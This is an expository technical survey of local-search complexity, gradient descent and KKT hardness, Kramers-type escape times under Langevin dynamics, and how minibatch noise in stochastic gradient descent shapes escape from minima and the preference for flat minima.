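PLS-completeness concerns all possible algorithms. Step-by-step search can be proved slow without any unproved assumption, since some Max-Cut instances have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to a local optimum is exponentially long. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) summarise how the difficulty depends on the number of edges per vertex in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*. With at most three edges per vertex, the number of moves grows no faster than the square of the number of vertices. With four, exponentially long sequences can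 be unavoidable, but whether the problem is PLS-complete remains open. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* that the problem is PLS-complete with five.

Heimann and colleagues also built a problem that clearly separates slow descent from trapping. Its 2n + 1 variables stand in a line, each takes one of five values, and the objective depends only on single variables and adjacent pairs. From the starting assignment, exactly one move improves the objective at each step, always by 1. The search needs 2^(n+3) − 7 moves, which is about 8.4 million with 41 variables. With 101 variables, it needs about 9 quadrillion, which would take 285 years at a million moves per second. The search never has to cross a barrier, because a better neighbour is available at every step until it ends. By contrast, an algorithm that works along the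 line, recording the best total for each value of the current variable, finds the global optimum quickly.

Choosing the right moves can sometimes shorten a descent, but finding them is itself a hard problem. In *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026) proved this hardness for two broad families of problems, even when a local optimum is only a few moves away. Their proof assumes FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture about which problems become easy when one chosen quantity is small. They also found that local search becomes tractable when the input contains few distinct weights.

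These are worst cases, and local search usually finishes quickly in practice, as *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019) observes. This is partly because long descents need finely tuned weights. Elsässer and Tscheuschner added a little Gaussian noise to the weights of graphs in which the number of edges per vertex grows at most logarithmically. With high probability, every sequence of single moves then ends in polynomial time. However, *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* shows that a search which may move three vertices at once can remain slow despite the noise.

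### Gradient descent as a kind of local search

Gradient descent belongs to the same framework. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues studied it on a bounded region. If a step leaves the region, the method moves back to the nearest point inside. It can stop at a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where either the gradient is zero or the boundary blocks any further local descent.

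With limited precision, the search can stop under either of two conditions. If it stops when the next step would lower f by no more than ε, it is a local search, so the task belongs to PLS. If it stops when the next step would move the point by no more than ε, it is a search for a fixed point, so the task belongs to another class, PPAD. In the standard PPAD problem, each node of an enormous network has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given a node where a line of arrows begins, the goal is to find another end of a line. One must exist because the network is finite and the line cannot loop back on itself, but following the arrows could take exponentially long.

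In 2011, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS, for continuous local search, to describe problems that combine both features. They conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap between PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues disproved this by showing that finding a KKT point is as hard as any problem in the overlap, even when the region is a unit square. Hence

CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

The overlap between PPAD and PLS is therefore exactly the set of problems that reduce to gradient descent on a bounded region. A fast general algorithm for finding KKT points would solve at least one problem in any pair made up of a PPAD problem and a PLS problem. This is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, though weaker than a proof of NP-hardness.

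The result depends on very high precision. The standard bound on the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of size ε is of order 1/ε². This is manageable for ε = 0.001, but for ε = 10⁻⁵⁰ it is of order 10¹⁰⁰, even though writing down ε takes only about 50 digits. Large weights slow a discrete search in much the same way, by allowing an enormous number of tiny improvements.

Later work found the same hardness in much simpler functions. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) proved that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete for quadratic polynomials when every variable lies between 0 and 1. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extended this to bilinear polynomials, which contain products of different variables but no squares. *CLS Hardness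 of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) covers two-dimensional problems that minimise over one variable and maximise over the other.

Whether the hardness requires very large or very small coefficients depends on whether the polynomial has squared terms. A bilinear polynomial has none and is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, so it has a minimum at a corner of the box, where every variable is 0 or 1. A discrete local search that flips one variable at a time therefore ends at a KKT point. With small whole-number coefficients, each flip lowers the polynomial by at least 1 and the total range is small, so the search finishes quickly. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, proved that with squared terms the problem stays CLS-complete even when the coefficients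 are small. Their construction uses chains of extra variables that repeatedly halve a value, so the exponentially fine precision comes from the variables instead of the coefficients.

### The two cases compared

| | Continuous loss | Discrete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby points | Everything within a small distance | Whatever one move can reach |
| Checking for a local minimum | NP-hard in general | Easy if there are few neighbours |
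| Flat places | Saddles | Plateaus |
| Size of a step | Adjustable | Set by the choice of moves |
| Motion at low temperature | Small fluctuations continue | Almost none |

A grid turns a continuous problem into a discrete one. Anagnostides and colleagues use a grid in their proof, where each move shifts one coordinate to the next grid value. They show that local minima on a fine enough grid approximately satisfy the KKT conditions. A coarse grid can create traps. The function 100(x − y)² + (x + y)² has a single minimum at the origin, at the bottom of a narrow diagonal valley. On a grid with spacing 0.1, a search at (1, 1) is stuck because the value there is 4 and changing either coordinate to 0.9 raises it to 4.61. With spacing 0.01, a best-improvement search gets as far as (0.25, 0.25) before it sticks. Gradient descent with small steps continues to the origin because it can change both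 coordinates at once.

Changing several variables at once can lower a function even when changing each one alone doesn't, which also explains why local minima can be hard to recognise in continuous problems. A point is a local minimum if the gradient is zero and every Hessian eigenvalue is positive, but it can be harder to tell when some eigenvalues are zero or the point lies on a boundary. For example, take x² + y² − 3xy, where x and y can't be negative. At the origin the gradient is zero, and increasing x or y alone raises the function, but increasing both by t lowers it to −t². With many variables, the combination that lowers the function might involve any subset of them. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020) explains why this makes recognising a local minimum NP-hard for quadratic functions with linear constraints, and proves that finding one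 is hard too. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) gives a fast test for local minima of cubic polynomials without constraints.

Discrete local search defines a local minimum by comparing a state with a short list of neighbours. If any neighbour is lower, the search finds it, so it doesn't stall with lower points right beside it, as gradient descent can at a saddle. Plateaus can still slow it down. A small push away from a saddle grows exponentially, but nothing amplifies a move on a plateau, and a random walk takes about L² moves to cover a distance of L.

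Step size also plays a different role. Large steps can raise the energy in gradient descent, but a discrete search that accepts only improvements never raises it, however much a move changes the configuration. A larger move can take the search past a barrier, but only if it reaches a lower-energy configuration on the other side.

The two cases also behave differently at low temperatures. Near the local minimum of the running example, where the curvature is 7.38, x typically fluctuates by √(T/7.38) under Langevin dynamics. That is 0.12 at T = 0.1 and 0.08 at T = 0.05, and the search keeps moving at any temperature above zero. In the independent set problem, the smallest possible rise in energy is 1. Under the Metropolis rule, a search on the full smaller side accepts a proposed deletion about once in 22,000 attempts at T = 0.1 and once in 485 million at T = 0.05, so it freezes well before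 the temperature reaches zero. At exactly zero, as Chen and colleagues note, it becomes a randomised greedy algorithm that only adds vertices.

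## How long thermal noise takes to cross a barrier

Under Langevin dynamics, a series of random kicks eventually carries a search out of any local minimum. For a single variable, a short calculation gives the average wait and shows why halving the temperature can make a short wait impractically long.

### Why the long-run distribution is the Boltzmann one

Imagine a large crowd of independent searches that all follow dx = −∇f dt + √(2T) dW, and let p(x, t) be their density at point x and time t. Descent carries them downhill with velocity −∇f, while the noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones. The net flow is

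J = −p∇f − T∇p

The Fokker–Planck equation gives the density's rate of change as −∇·J. If p is proportional to exp(−f/T), its gradient is −p∇f/T, so the two terms of J cancel at every point and the density does not change over time. Berglund also gives a stronger property called detailed balance, which means that in this state searches travel from any x to any y as often as from y to x.

A computer has to use steps of a finite size η:

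x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k) + √(2ηT) ξ_k

where ξ_k is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps, so a wait of 1,000 time units takes 100,000 steps at η = 0.01.

### Kramers' escape time

Let τ(x) be the mean time that a search from x needs to reach a target c in the other well. In a short time dt, the search uses up dt and moves to a nearby point, where the mean remaining time is slightly different. Averaging over the kicks gives

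Tτ″ − f′τ′ = −1, with τ(c) = 0

Multiplying by exp(−f/T)/T turns the left side into the derivative of exp(−f/T)τ′. For a target to the left of the start, as in the running example, two integrations give

τ(x) = (1/T) ∫_c^x exp(f(z)/T) [ ∫_z^∞ exp(−f(y)/T) dy ] dz

This result is exact. Kramers' formula follows from it by approximations that improve as T falls. The outer integral gets nearly all its value from points z near the barrier top b. For those points, the inner integral covers practically the whole starting well, so the double integral splits into a product. Replacing f by a parabola at the minimum a makes the inner integral exp(−f(a)/T)·√(2πT/f″(a)). A parabola at the barrier top makes the outer one exp(f(b)/T)·√(2πT/|f″(b)|). In the product the factors of T cancel, which leaves

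τ ≈ 2π/√(f″(a)|f″(b)|) · exp(Δf/T)

where Δf = f(b) − f(a) is the barrier height. The exact starting point and target have dropped out, because moving either of them within its well changes the time by very little.

In the running example, the curvatures are 7.38 and −3.97, so τ ≈ 1.16·exp(0.81/T) for escape from the worse well. We can check the accuracy of this approximation by evaluating the exact double integral numerically.

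| T | Kramers' formula | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 12.0 million | 12.3 million |

At T = 0.2, the barrier is only four times the temperature, and the formula is 11% too low. The error falls to about 5% and then 2% as the temperature halves.

*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (Kim, 2026) tests the formula by simulating the same function without its tilt, (x² − 1)², whose barrier is 1. For temperatures from 0.22 to 0.50, the measured crossing rates were 0.81 to 1.30 times the predicted rates. Kim attributes the differences to limited sampling and the finite time step, but at T = 0.50 the barrier is only twice the temperature, so the formula itself is also rough there.

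Escaping from the better well to the worse one means crossing a barrier of 1.21, which takes about 190,000 time units at T = 0.1, about 50 times as long as escaping from the worse well. Detailed balance requires this ratio because crossings in the two directions must be equally frequent at equilibrium, and at this temperature the better well holds about 50 times as much probability as the worse one.

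### The width of the pass

With many variables, the search crosses at a saddle s instead of a barrier top. The corresponding result is the Eyring–Kramers formula, which also bears the name of the chemist Henry Eyring:

τ ≈ (2π/|λ₁(s)|) · √( |det ∇²f(s)| / det ∇²f(a) ) · exp(Δf/T)

Here λ₁(s) is the saddle's one negative Hessian eigenvalue, and each determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues at that point. In a direction with curvature λ, a search at temperature T typically fluctuates by √(T/λ), so sharply curved directions are narrow. Apart from the direction of crossing, the square root is therefore the ratio of the well's width to the pass's width. Crossing takes longer when the well is wide, because the search has more places to be other than the pass, and when the pass is narrow, because it is harder to hit.

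Adding y² to the running example leaves the escape time unchanged, because the curvature in y is 2 both in the well and at the saddle. If the curvature in y rose to 200 at the saddle, the pass would be ten times narrower and the escape time ten times longer, even with the same barrier height. Twenty extra directions, each four times as sharply curved at the saddle as in the well, would each double the escape time, making it 2²⁰, or about a million, times longer.

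Chemists and physicists used the formula for decades before Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues (2004) gave the first rigorous proof in more than one dimension, in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I*. Earlier theory had established the exponent but not the factor in front of the exponential. The 2004 proof shows that the true mean time equals the formula multiplied by 1 + O(√T |ln T|), so the relative error vanishes as T approaches zero. The theorem requires finitely many minima, no zero eigenvalues at the minima or the relevant saddles, and a function that grows fast enough at infinity. The target must also include every other minimum at least as low as the starting one.

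Their proof expresses the mean time as the Boltzmann weight of the starting well divided by a capacity, a quantity from electrostatics that measures how easily searches flow between two regions. In one dimension, the weight and the capacity correspond to the inner and outer integrals of the exact formula. With more variables, nobody can do the integrals exactly, but the capacity is the minimum of an energy over a set of trial functions. A well-chosen trial function therefore gives a tight upper bound on the capacity, and a simpler comparison problem gives the matching lower bound.

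When several saddles of the same height lead out of a well, their capacities add, so two identical saddles halve the wait. Bovier and colleagues also explain that some textbooks print π instead of 2π because they give the time to reach the saddle. From there, a search is about equally likely to fall back into the well or cross.

The formula breaks down if a minimum or saddle is flat, because a zero eigenvalue makes a determinant vanish. In *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring–Kramers Formula*, Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2023) replace the determinants with a ratio of the pass's smallest cross-section to its length, both weighted by Boltzmann factors. This gives an upper bound on the escape time even for flat points. They also treat saddles that a search must cross one after another, where the reciprocals of the capacities add, as they do for capacitors in series. Flatness changes the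 prefactor but not the exponential. For example, if the bottom of a one-dimensional well rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, the exact integral gives a prefactor proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving the temperature raises the prefactor by only 19%.

### A long wait and a quick crossing

Individual waits vary widely around the mean. In the worse well of the running example, a search settles into its usual fluctuations within a fraction of a time unit. After that, its chance of escaping in the next stretch of time is small and doesn't depend on how long it has already been there. Berglund describes these stretches as repeated attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, the search needs 1/p attempts on average.

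The waiting time approaches an exponential distribution as T falls. Martin Day proved in 1983 that the probability of waiting longer than s times the mean approaches exp(−s) in this limit. *Precise asymptotics of small eigenvalues of reversible diffusions in the metastable regime* proves the same result with errors that are exponentially small in 1/T. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (Shen, Herman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the median wait is then ln 2, or about 69%, of the mean.

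When the mean escape time is 3,700 time units, one search in ten escapes within 390 units, half escape within 2,600, and one in twenty is still trapped after 11,000. A search that has been trapped for 10,000 units is no closer to escaping than a new one. Running 100 independent searches in parallel reduces the mean time to the first escape to 37 units.

The crossing itself takes very little of this time. Cérou, Guyader and colleagues (2012), in *On the length of one-dimensional reactive paths*, studied the last part of an escape, after the search leaves the starting minimum's neighbourhood for good. They proved that its duration grows only as ln(1/T)/|f″(b)|, plus a random amount whose distribution doesn't depend on T. Their formula gives these mean crossing times for the running example, from 0.1 away from one minimum to 0.1 away from the other:

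| T | Mean wait | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 12 million | 0.91 |

The logarithm comes from the barrier top, where the slope vanishes and the search slows. *Noise-induced phase slips, log-periodic oscillations, and the Gumbel distribution* (2014) explains it by adding the times that noiseless motion takes to descend from two points, one on each side of the top, at distances proportional to √T. Away from the top, a search that succeeds climbs as fast as it would normally descend. Cérou and colleagues show this by selecting only the paths that reach the far side before returning to the start. As T falls, the average velocity of these paths on the way up approaches +f′ instead of −f′.

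### The least costly path

The same reversal holds with many variables. Around 1970, the mathematicians Alexander Wentzell and Mark Freidlin worked out the probability that a noisy search stays close to a given path φ(t). To leading exponential order it is exp(−S/T), where the cost S is

S = ¼ ∫ ‖dφ/dt + ∇f‖² dt

A path that follows gradient descent costs nothing, since dφ/dt = −∇f. Any other motion needs help from the noise, and the cost measures how much. For a path from a minimum a up to a saddle s, expanding the square gives

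S = ¼ ∫ ‖dφ/dt − ∇f‖² dt + f(s) − f(a)

The integral is never negative, and it vanishes when dφ/dt = ∇f. The path up with the least action is therefore gradient descent in reverse. Its action equals the barrier height, and the descent on the far side adds nothing. This is why the barrier height alone determines the exponent of the escape time, however wide the barrier is.

Other climbs are possible but less likely. Following the same route at k times the speed multiplies the action, the quantity that determines how unlikely a path is, by (k + 1)²/(4k), so a climb at double or half speed has 12.5% more action. At T = 0.05 in the running example, this makes it about 7.5 times less likely. The difference in likelihood grows as the temperature falls, so successful escapes look more and more alike. If one saddle is lower than all the others around a basin, nearly all searches leave close to it.

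Mathematicians call this approach large-deviation theory. It also applies when the drift is not the gradient of any function. The most likely path up then need not be the reverse of a descent path, and finding it requires minimising the action, a measure of how unlikely each path is, over all possible paths.

### Heat speeds escape but blurs the answer

Raising the temperature shortens every wait, but it also keeps the search from settling near the bottom of the well it reaches. In a quadratic well, a direction with curvature λ has a mean squared displacement of T/λ and contributes ½λ·T/λ = T/2 to the mean loss. The curvature cancels, so in d dimensions the mean excess loss is

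dT/2

To bring this down to ε, the temperature must be T = 2ε/d. Substituting this into the escape time puts the number of variables in the exponent:

exp(Δf/T) = exp(d·Δf/(2ε))

Suppose we add variables to the running example that each contribute y² to the objective. They are trivial to optimise and change neither the barrier nor the prefactor. However, the fluctuations in each one raise the mean excess loss, so keeping that loss at about 0.1 requires a lower temperature.

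| Variables | Temperature | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 12 million |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The requirement is different if the answer must lie within a distance r of the global minimum. The mean squared distance from the minimum is the temperature T times the sum of 1/λ over all directions, where λ is the curvature in each direction, so the flattest directions contribute most. Shen and colleagues analyse the case where d variables contribute separately, each with the same barrier Δf and the same curvature λ at the global minimum. At the best fixed temperature, the escape time then grows as exp(d·Δf/(λr²)), so halving r quadruples the exponent.

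### Guarantees and lower bounds at a fixed temperature

Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, proved a bound for the finite-step algorithm. They assume that the curvature is bounded and that far from the origin the slope points back strongly enough to keep the search from drifting away. (The running example would qualify only if its steep outer walls became parabolas.) With T of order ε/d, up to logarithms, the mean excess loss falls below ε after a number of steps of order

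d C² / (T² ε²)

again up to logarithms. C is the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how slowly the search approaches the Boltzmann distribution and may grow exponentially with both 1/T and d. It enters squared because a slow approach needs a long run, and the errors from finite steps build up during that run unless the steps shrink as C grows.

The power of C matters far more than the other factors. Naldi and colleagues report that the earlier bound by Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky contains C⁵. If C is ten million, about exp(0.81/0.05), then C² is 10¹⁴ and C⁵ is 10³⁵. Naldi and colleagues also choose T as high as their proof allows, because a needlessly low temperature would increase C exponentially. They point out that even a quadratic function needs a temperature of 2ε/d, so no analysis of this method could avoid that requirement. Their results also cover approximate gradients, including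 those estimated from function values alone.

An upper bound on the number of steps doesn't show that the method needs that many. *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (Herman, Ozgul and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound for a function that is the sum of d copies of a one-variable function with several wells, one copy per variable. A ball of radius 2r has 2^d times the volume of a ball of radius r, so almost all the Boltzmann weight lies outside the smaller ball unless the temperature T is of order 1/d or lower. Reaching accuracy ε requires T of order ε/d, and the time to approach the Boltzmann distribution is then at least exponential in d/ε. A method that uses the sum structure can solve the same problem easily by optimising each variable separately.

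The exponential wait depends on having separate wells. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, studied functions whose minima form a single connected set, and proved that Langevin dynamics then needs a time of order 1/T at low temperatures, up to logarithms. Their example is f(x) = ‖x‖³/3 − ‖x‖²/2. In one dimension it has two wells, at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height 1/6. In two dimensions the minima form a circle around the hill at the origin, and the search can drift along the circle without climbing. At T = 0.01, crossing the hill in one dimension takes about 109 million time units by Kramers' formula, while drifting to the opposite side of the circle takes about 490.

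They present such functions as a model for neural networks with more parameters than the data require, whose loss minima often seem to form connected sets. But the theorem applies only when there are no saddles outside the region around the minima, so it covers only a simple version of that case.

Another way to avoid the barrier's height is to change what moves. Shen and colleagues apply noisy gradient descent to a whole chain of linked points, a technique borrowed from simulations of quantum particles. The chain can pass over a barrier a few links at a time, and the exponent of its escape time contains

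B = 2 ∫ √(2(f(x) − f(a))) dx

in place of the barrier height, with the integral running across the barrier. A tall barrier can have a small B if it is thin. For separable functions with the same curvature λ at the global minimum in each variable, the chain has the smaller exponent when B is below 2Δf/√λ. In one of their examples, a narrow spike divides a parabola, and the exponent for ordinary noisy descent is about 8.5 times larger. The running example has a broad barrier, with B about 2.9 against a limit of 0.55, so the chain would do worse there. Both methods still take exponentially long as d grows.

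### Exploring hot and finishing cold

The temperature has to be low only if the noisy search must also produce the final answer. If plain gradient descent finishes the job, the noisy search only has to reach the right basin. Herman and colleagues show that adding this final descent reduces the time for their separable functions from exponential to a power of d.

A loss that sums a thousand independent copies of the running example, each with its own variable, illustrates the difference. At T = 0.054, each variable is in its better well about 99.93% of the time, so all thousand are there together about half the time. A single variable escapes from the worse well in about 4 million time units, and because the variables move independently, waiting for all of them takes only several times as long. The mean excess loss at this temperature is still about 27, but gradient descent removes it if it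 starts when every variable is in its better well. Reaching a mean excess of 0.1 with noise alone would require T = 0.0002, where the escape time has more than 1,700 digits.

The temperature for the hot phase falls only as 1/ln d, because each variable is allowed a failure probability of about 1/d. Substituting T ≈ 0.40/ln d into exp(0.81/T) shows that the wait grows roughly as d². The exponent is the barrier height divided by the difference in depth between the wells, so a higher barrier or a smaller advantage for the better well can still make the exponent very large.

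Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, analyse a general version. They run N Langevin searches at a fixed temperature, keep the best point that any of them visits, and start gradient descent from there. The method doesn't have to recognise the right basin. For a failure probability of at most δ, their low-temperature estimate of the total time is

N · exp( E ln(1/δ) / (ηN) ) + (1/μ) ln(c/ε)

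E is slightly larger than the dominant barrier, and μ and c describe how fast descent converges in the right basin. Every point whose excess loss is below the margin η leads to a global minimum. In the running example, η is 0.40, the difference between the two minima. The accuracy ε appears only in the second term, so each further digit of accuracy adds the same small amount of descent. In the same kind of estimate for simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature gradually, ε replaces η in the exponent.

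Extra searches help because the method fails only if all of them fail. Each can then be less reliable, which permits a higher temperature. With a barrier of 0.81, a margin of 0.40 and a failure probability δ of one in a million, the exploration term is about 10¹² for one search, 2 million for two and 33,000 for three. These numbers show how the amount of computation scales but can't be used to predict running times, because the estimate leaves out constant factors and assumes that the number of searches, N, is small compared with ln(1/δ).

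The omitted factors can be large when the number of variables, d, is large. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that the best of N independent samples from a fixed-temperature Boltzmann distribution has an excess loss that shrinks only as N^(−2/d). Without a final descent, reducing that loss a hundredfold would take 10^d times as many samples. Lowering the temperature to suit the desired accuracy ε improves the dependence on ε, but the factor in front then grows rapidly with d. In their experiments on standard test functions with many minima, the low-temperature estimates were useful guides in some cases and quantitatively unreliable in others.

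## How the noise of stochastic gradient descent differs from heat

In most learning problems, the loss is an average over N training examples, f(x) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(x), and computing its exact gradient means going through all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves time by using a minibatch, a small random subset of the examples, at each step. The resulting gradient is correct on average, but each estimate has a small error. These errors move the search around much as heat does, but their strength depends on the data and on where the search is, so Kramers' formula can give a badly wrong escape time.

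### From minibatches to a temperature

The gradients of the individual examples at x scatter around their average, ∇f, with covariance

S = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ_i ∇ℓ_iᵀ − ∇f ∇fᵀ

A minibatch of B randomly chosen examples averages out part of this scatter and leaves noise with mean zero and covariance C = S/B. (This assumes that B is much smaller than N. A minibatch that contained every example would have no noise at all.) An SGD step is then

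x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k) + ηC^{1/2} ξ_k

where ξ_k has mean zero and unit variance in every direction. If σ² is the variance of the single-example gradients in some direction, the random kick in that direction has variance η²σ²/B. The kick in a finite step of Langevin dynamics has variance 2ηT. Setting the two equal gives a rough effective temperature:

T = ησ²/(2B)

Doubling the step size or halving the batch size doubles this temperature.

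Suppose the loss of example i is the running example plus a_i x, where the a_i follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. Each minibatch then tilts the function by a random amount that is the same at every x, so the noise closely resembles heat. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the temperature is 0.05, and leaving the worse well takes about 12 million time units, or 1.2 billion steps. With B = 2, the exponent in the escape time doubles, and leaving takes about 120 trillion time units.

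In real training, σ² varies with both direction and position.

### Sharp directions get more noise

Near a minimum the average gradient is almost zero, so C is roughly the average of ∇ℓ_i∇ℓ_iᵀ divided by B. Many losses are the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data. For these, statisticians call that average the Fisher information, and it approximately equals the Hessian H when the model fits well. Hence

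C ≈ H/B

In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) compared the two matrices entry by entry for a three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For trained networks, the correlation was as high as 0.999. On a second dataset, the best-fitting ratio of C to H/B was 1.004.

The temperature in a direction of curvature h is therefore about ηh/(2B), which is higher in sharp directions than in flat ones. Under heat, the search's mean squared displacement is T/h, so it strays further in flat directions. Under the noise of stochastic gradient descent, the curvature cancels, and the mean squared displacement is about η/(2B) in every direction.

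To find the escape time, Xie and colleagues divided the climb into two parts. The search climbs a fraction s of the barrier at the temperature of the minimum, ηh_a/(2B), and the rest at the temperature of the saddle, η|h_b|/(2B), where h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the escape direction. Each part adds its height divided by its temperature to the exponent:

τ = (2π/|h_b|) · exp[ (2BΔf/η) · ( s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b| ) ]

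The determinants in the Eyring–Kramers formula no longer appear. Thermal noise is less likely to carry a system through a narrow pass than a wide one, but in stochastic gradient descent the narrow pass's steep walls also come with stronger sideways noise, and the two effects cancel.

With η = 0.1 and s = ½, the formula gives these escape times from the worse well of the running example, if its noise followed the curvature:

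| Batch size | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 820 |
| 4 | 430,000 |
| 8 | 120 billion |

The curvature of the minimum now appears in the exponent. If h_a doubled while the barrier stayed the same, a search under heat would escape about 1.4 times sooner. By the formula, SGD with a batch size of 8 would escape about 80 times sooner. Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favors flat minima exponentially, while heat favors them only by a power of the curvature. They also use the formula to explain why training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, and why raising the step size along with the batch size helps.

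The formula shows trends better than it predicts times, because it doesn't determine s. For a batch size of 4, changing s from 1 to 0 raises the predicted time from 10,000 to 18 million time units. The noise also can't follow the curvature all the way from the local minimum to the barrier top. The curvature between them is zero at x = 0.577, so the rule would leave no noise where the slope is steepest.

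Xie and colleagues tested the trends on the ten-dimensional Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test problem with many minima. They ran 100 escapes for each setting and varied the sharpness by shrinking the landscape sideways, which multiplies every curvature by a factor k without changing the barrier height. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape time grew linearly with B, 1/η and 1/k, with correlations above 0.99.

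Small networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons gave similar lines on four datasets. A network counted as having escaped when any weight moved more than 0.05 from its trained value, and nobody located a saddle, so the result is much weaker evidence for barrier crossing. A single bowl with no barrier would produce the same three straight lines. If the bowl has curvature h, its height at distance r is ½hr² and its temperature is ηh/(2B), so the exponent for getting that far is their ratio, Br²/η. Shrinking the landscape divides r² by k, which makes the exponent Br²/(ηk).

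### Flat valleys and freezing

These escape times assume that the landscape around the search stays the same, but training moves the search into regions with different curvature. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when SGD settles on its final valley. They trained a network on MNIST, saved copies at many points during training, and continued from each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each copy slid to the bottom of the valley it was in when saved.

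Copies from later in training reached flatter valleys with lower test loss. To decide whether two copies had reached the same valley, Yang and colleagues compared which test images they misclassified. Comparing weights directly would mislead, because renumbering the neurons changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. Early copies made different mistakes, but after a certain point, which the paper calls the freezing time, all later copies made nearly the same ones. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

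Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with step sizes η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times. With time measured as the number of steps times η, a larger η/B delayed freezing and led to flatter final valleys. Test accuracy hardly changed on this easy task.

The explanation uses a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them grows. Noise is weaker in flatter valleys, so it decreases during training, like a falling temperature, until the search can no longer cross the barrier. Until then, the search spends more time in the flatter valley.

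Stronger noise has two opposite effects in this model. At any fixed stage of training, it weakens the preference for the flatter valley, just as a higher temperature makes two wells more equally likely. But it also lets the search keep crossing between valleys until a later stage, when the preference is stronger. The second effect is larger, so stronger noise favors the flatter valley overall. If the sharper valley has γ times the curvature of the flatter one, the odds of ending in the flatter valley grow roughly as the noise strength to the power (γ − 1)/2. With γ = 3, doubling the noise roughly doubles the odds.

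The experiment shows convincingly that the search changes valleys early in training, but not that it climbs over barriers to do so. A search can drift sideways across a ridge while its loss keeps falling. Yang and colleagues found barriers along interpolation paths between the final solutions, but other paths may have lower peaks.

### Noise that shrinks with the loss

With squared loss, the strength of the noise depends on the loss itself. The loss of one example is half its squared error, and its gradient is the error times the gradient of the network's output. An example with a large error therefore contributes a large gradient, and one that the network fits exactly contributes none. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, assumed that the squared errors are uncorrelated with the squared output gradients. The average of their product is then the product of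 their averages, and near a minimum

C ≈ (2f(x)/B) · H

For squared loss, this matches C ≈ H/B only where the loss is ½. Interpreting squared loss as a log-probability assumes that the errors have variance 1, which makes the average loss ½.

The temperature in a direction of curvature h is now ηhf(x)/B, so it rises as the search climbs. In one dimension the search follows

dx = −f′(x) dt + √(2ηh f(x)/B) dW

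Mori and colleagues simplified this by measuring time on a different clock, u, which runs faster where the loss is higher: du = f(x) dt. Per unit of u, the drift is −f′/f, which is the downward slope of ln f. The variance of the noise per unit of u is 2ηh/B, which no longer depends on x. The equation becomes

dx = −(ln f)′ du + √(2ηh/B) dW

This is ordinary Langevin dynamics with ln f as the objective and a constant temperature of ηh/B. The barrier on this new landscape is ln f(s) − ln f(a), where a is the minimum and s the saddle. Dividing it by the temperature and taking the exponential gives the ratio f(s)/f(a) raised to the power B/(ηh). Including the prefactors, and assuming n sharp directions with all the others flat, the escape time is

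τ ≈ 2π/√(h_a|h_s|) · ( f(s)/f(a) )^( B/(ηh_a) + 1 − n/2 )

Each extra sharp direction shortens the escape time by a factor of the square root of the loss ratio, because the pass is wider than the well in that direction.

For a batch size of 10, a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 50, B/(ηh) = 20. With two sharp directions, the exponent is 20 + 1 − 1 = 20. If the saddle has twice the loss of the minimum, the barrier slows escape by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

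What matters is now the ratio of the losses instead of their difference. In each row below, the search has to climb by 0.1.

| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the saddle | Ratio | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

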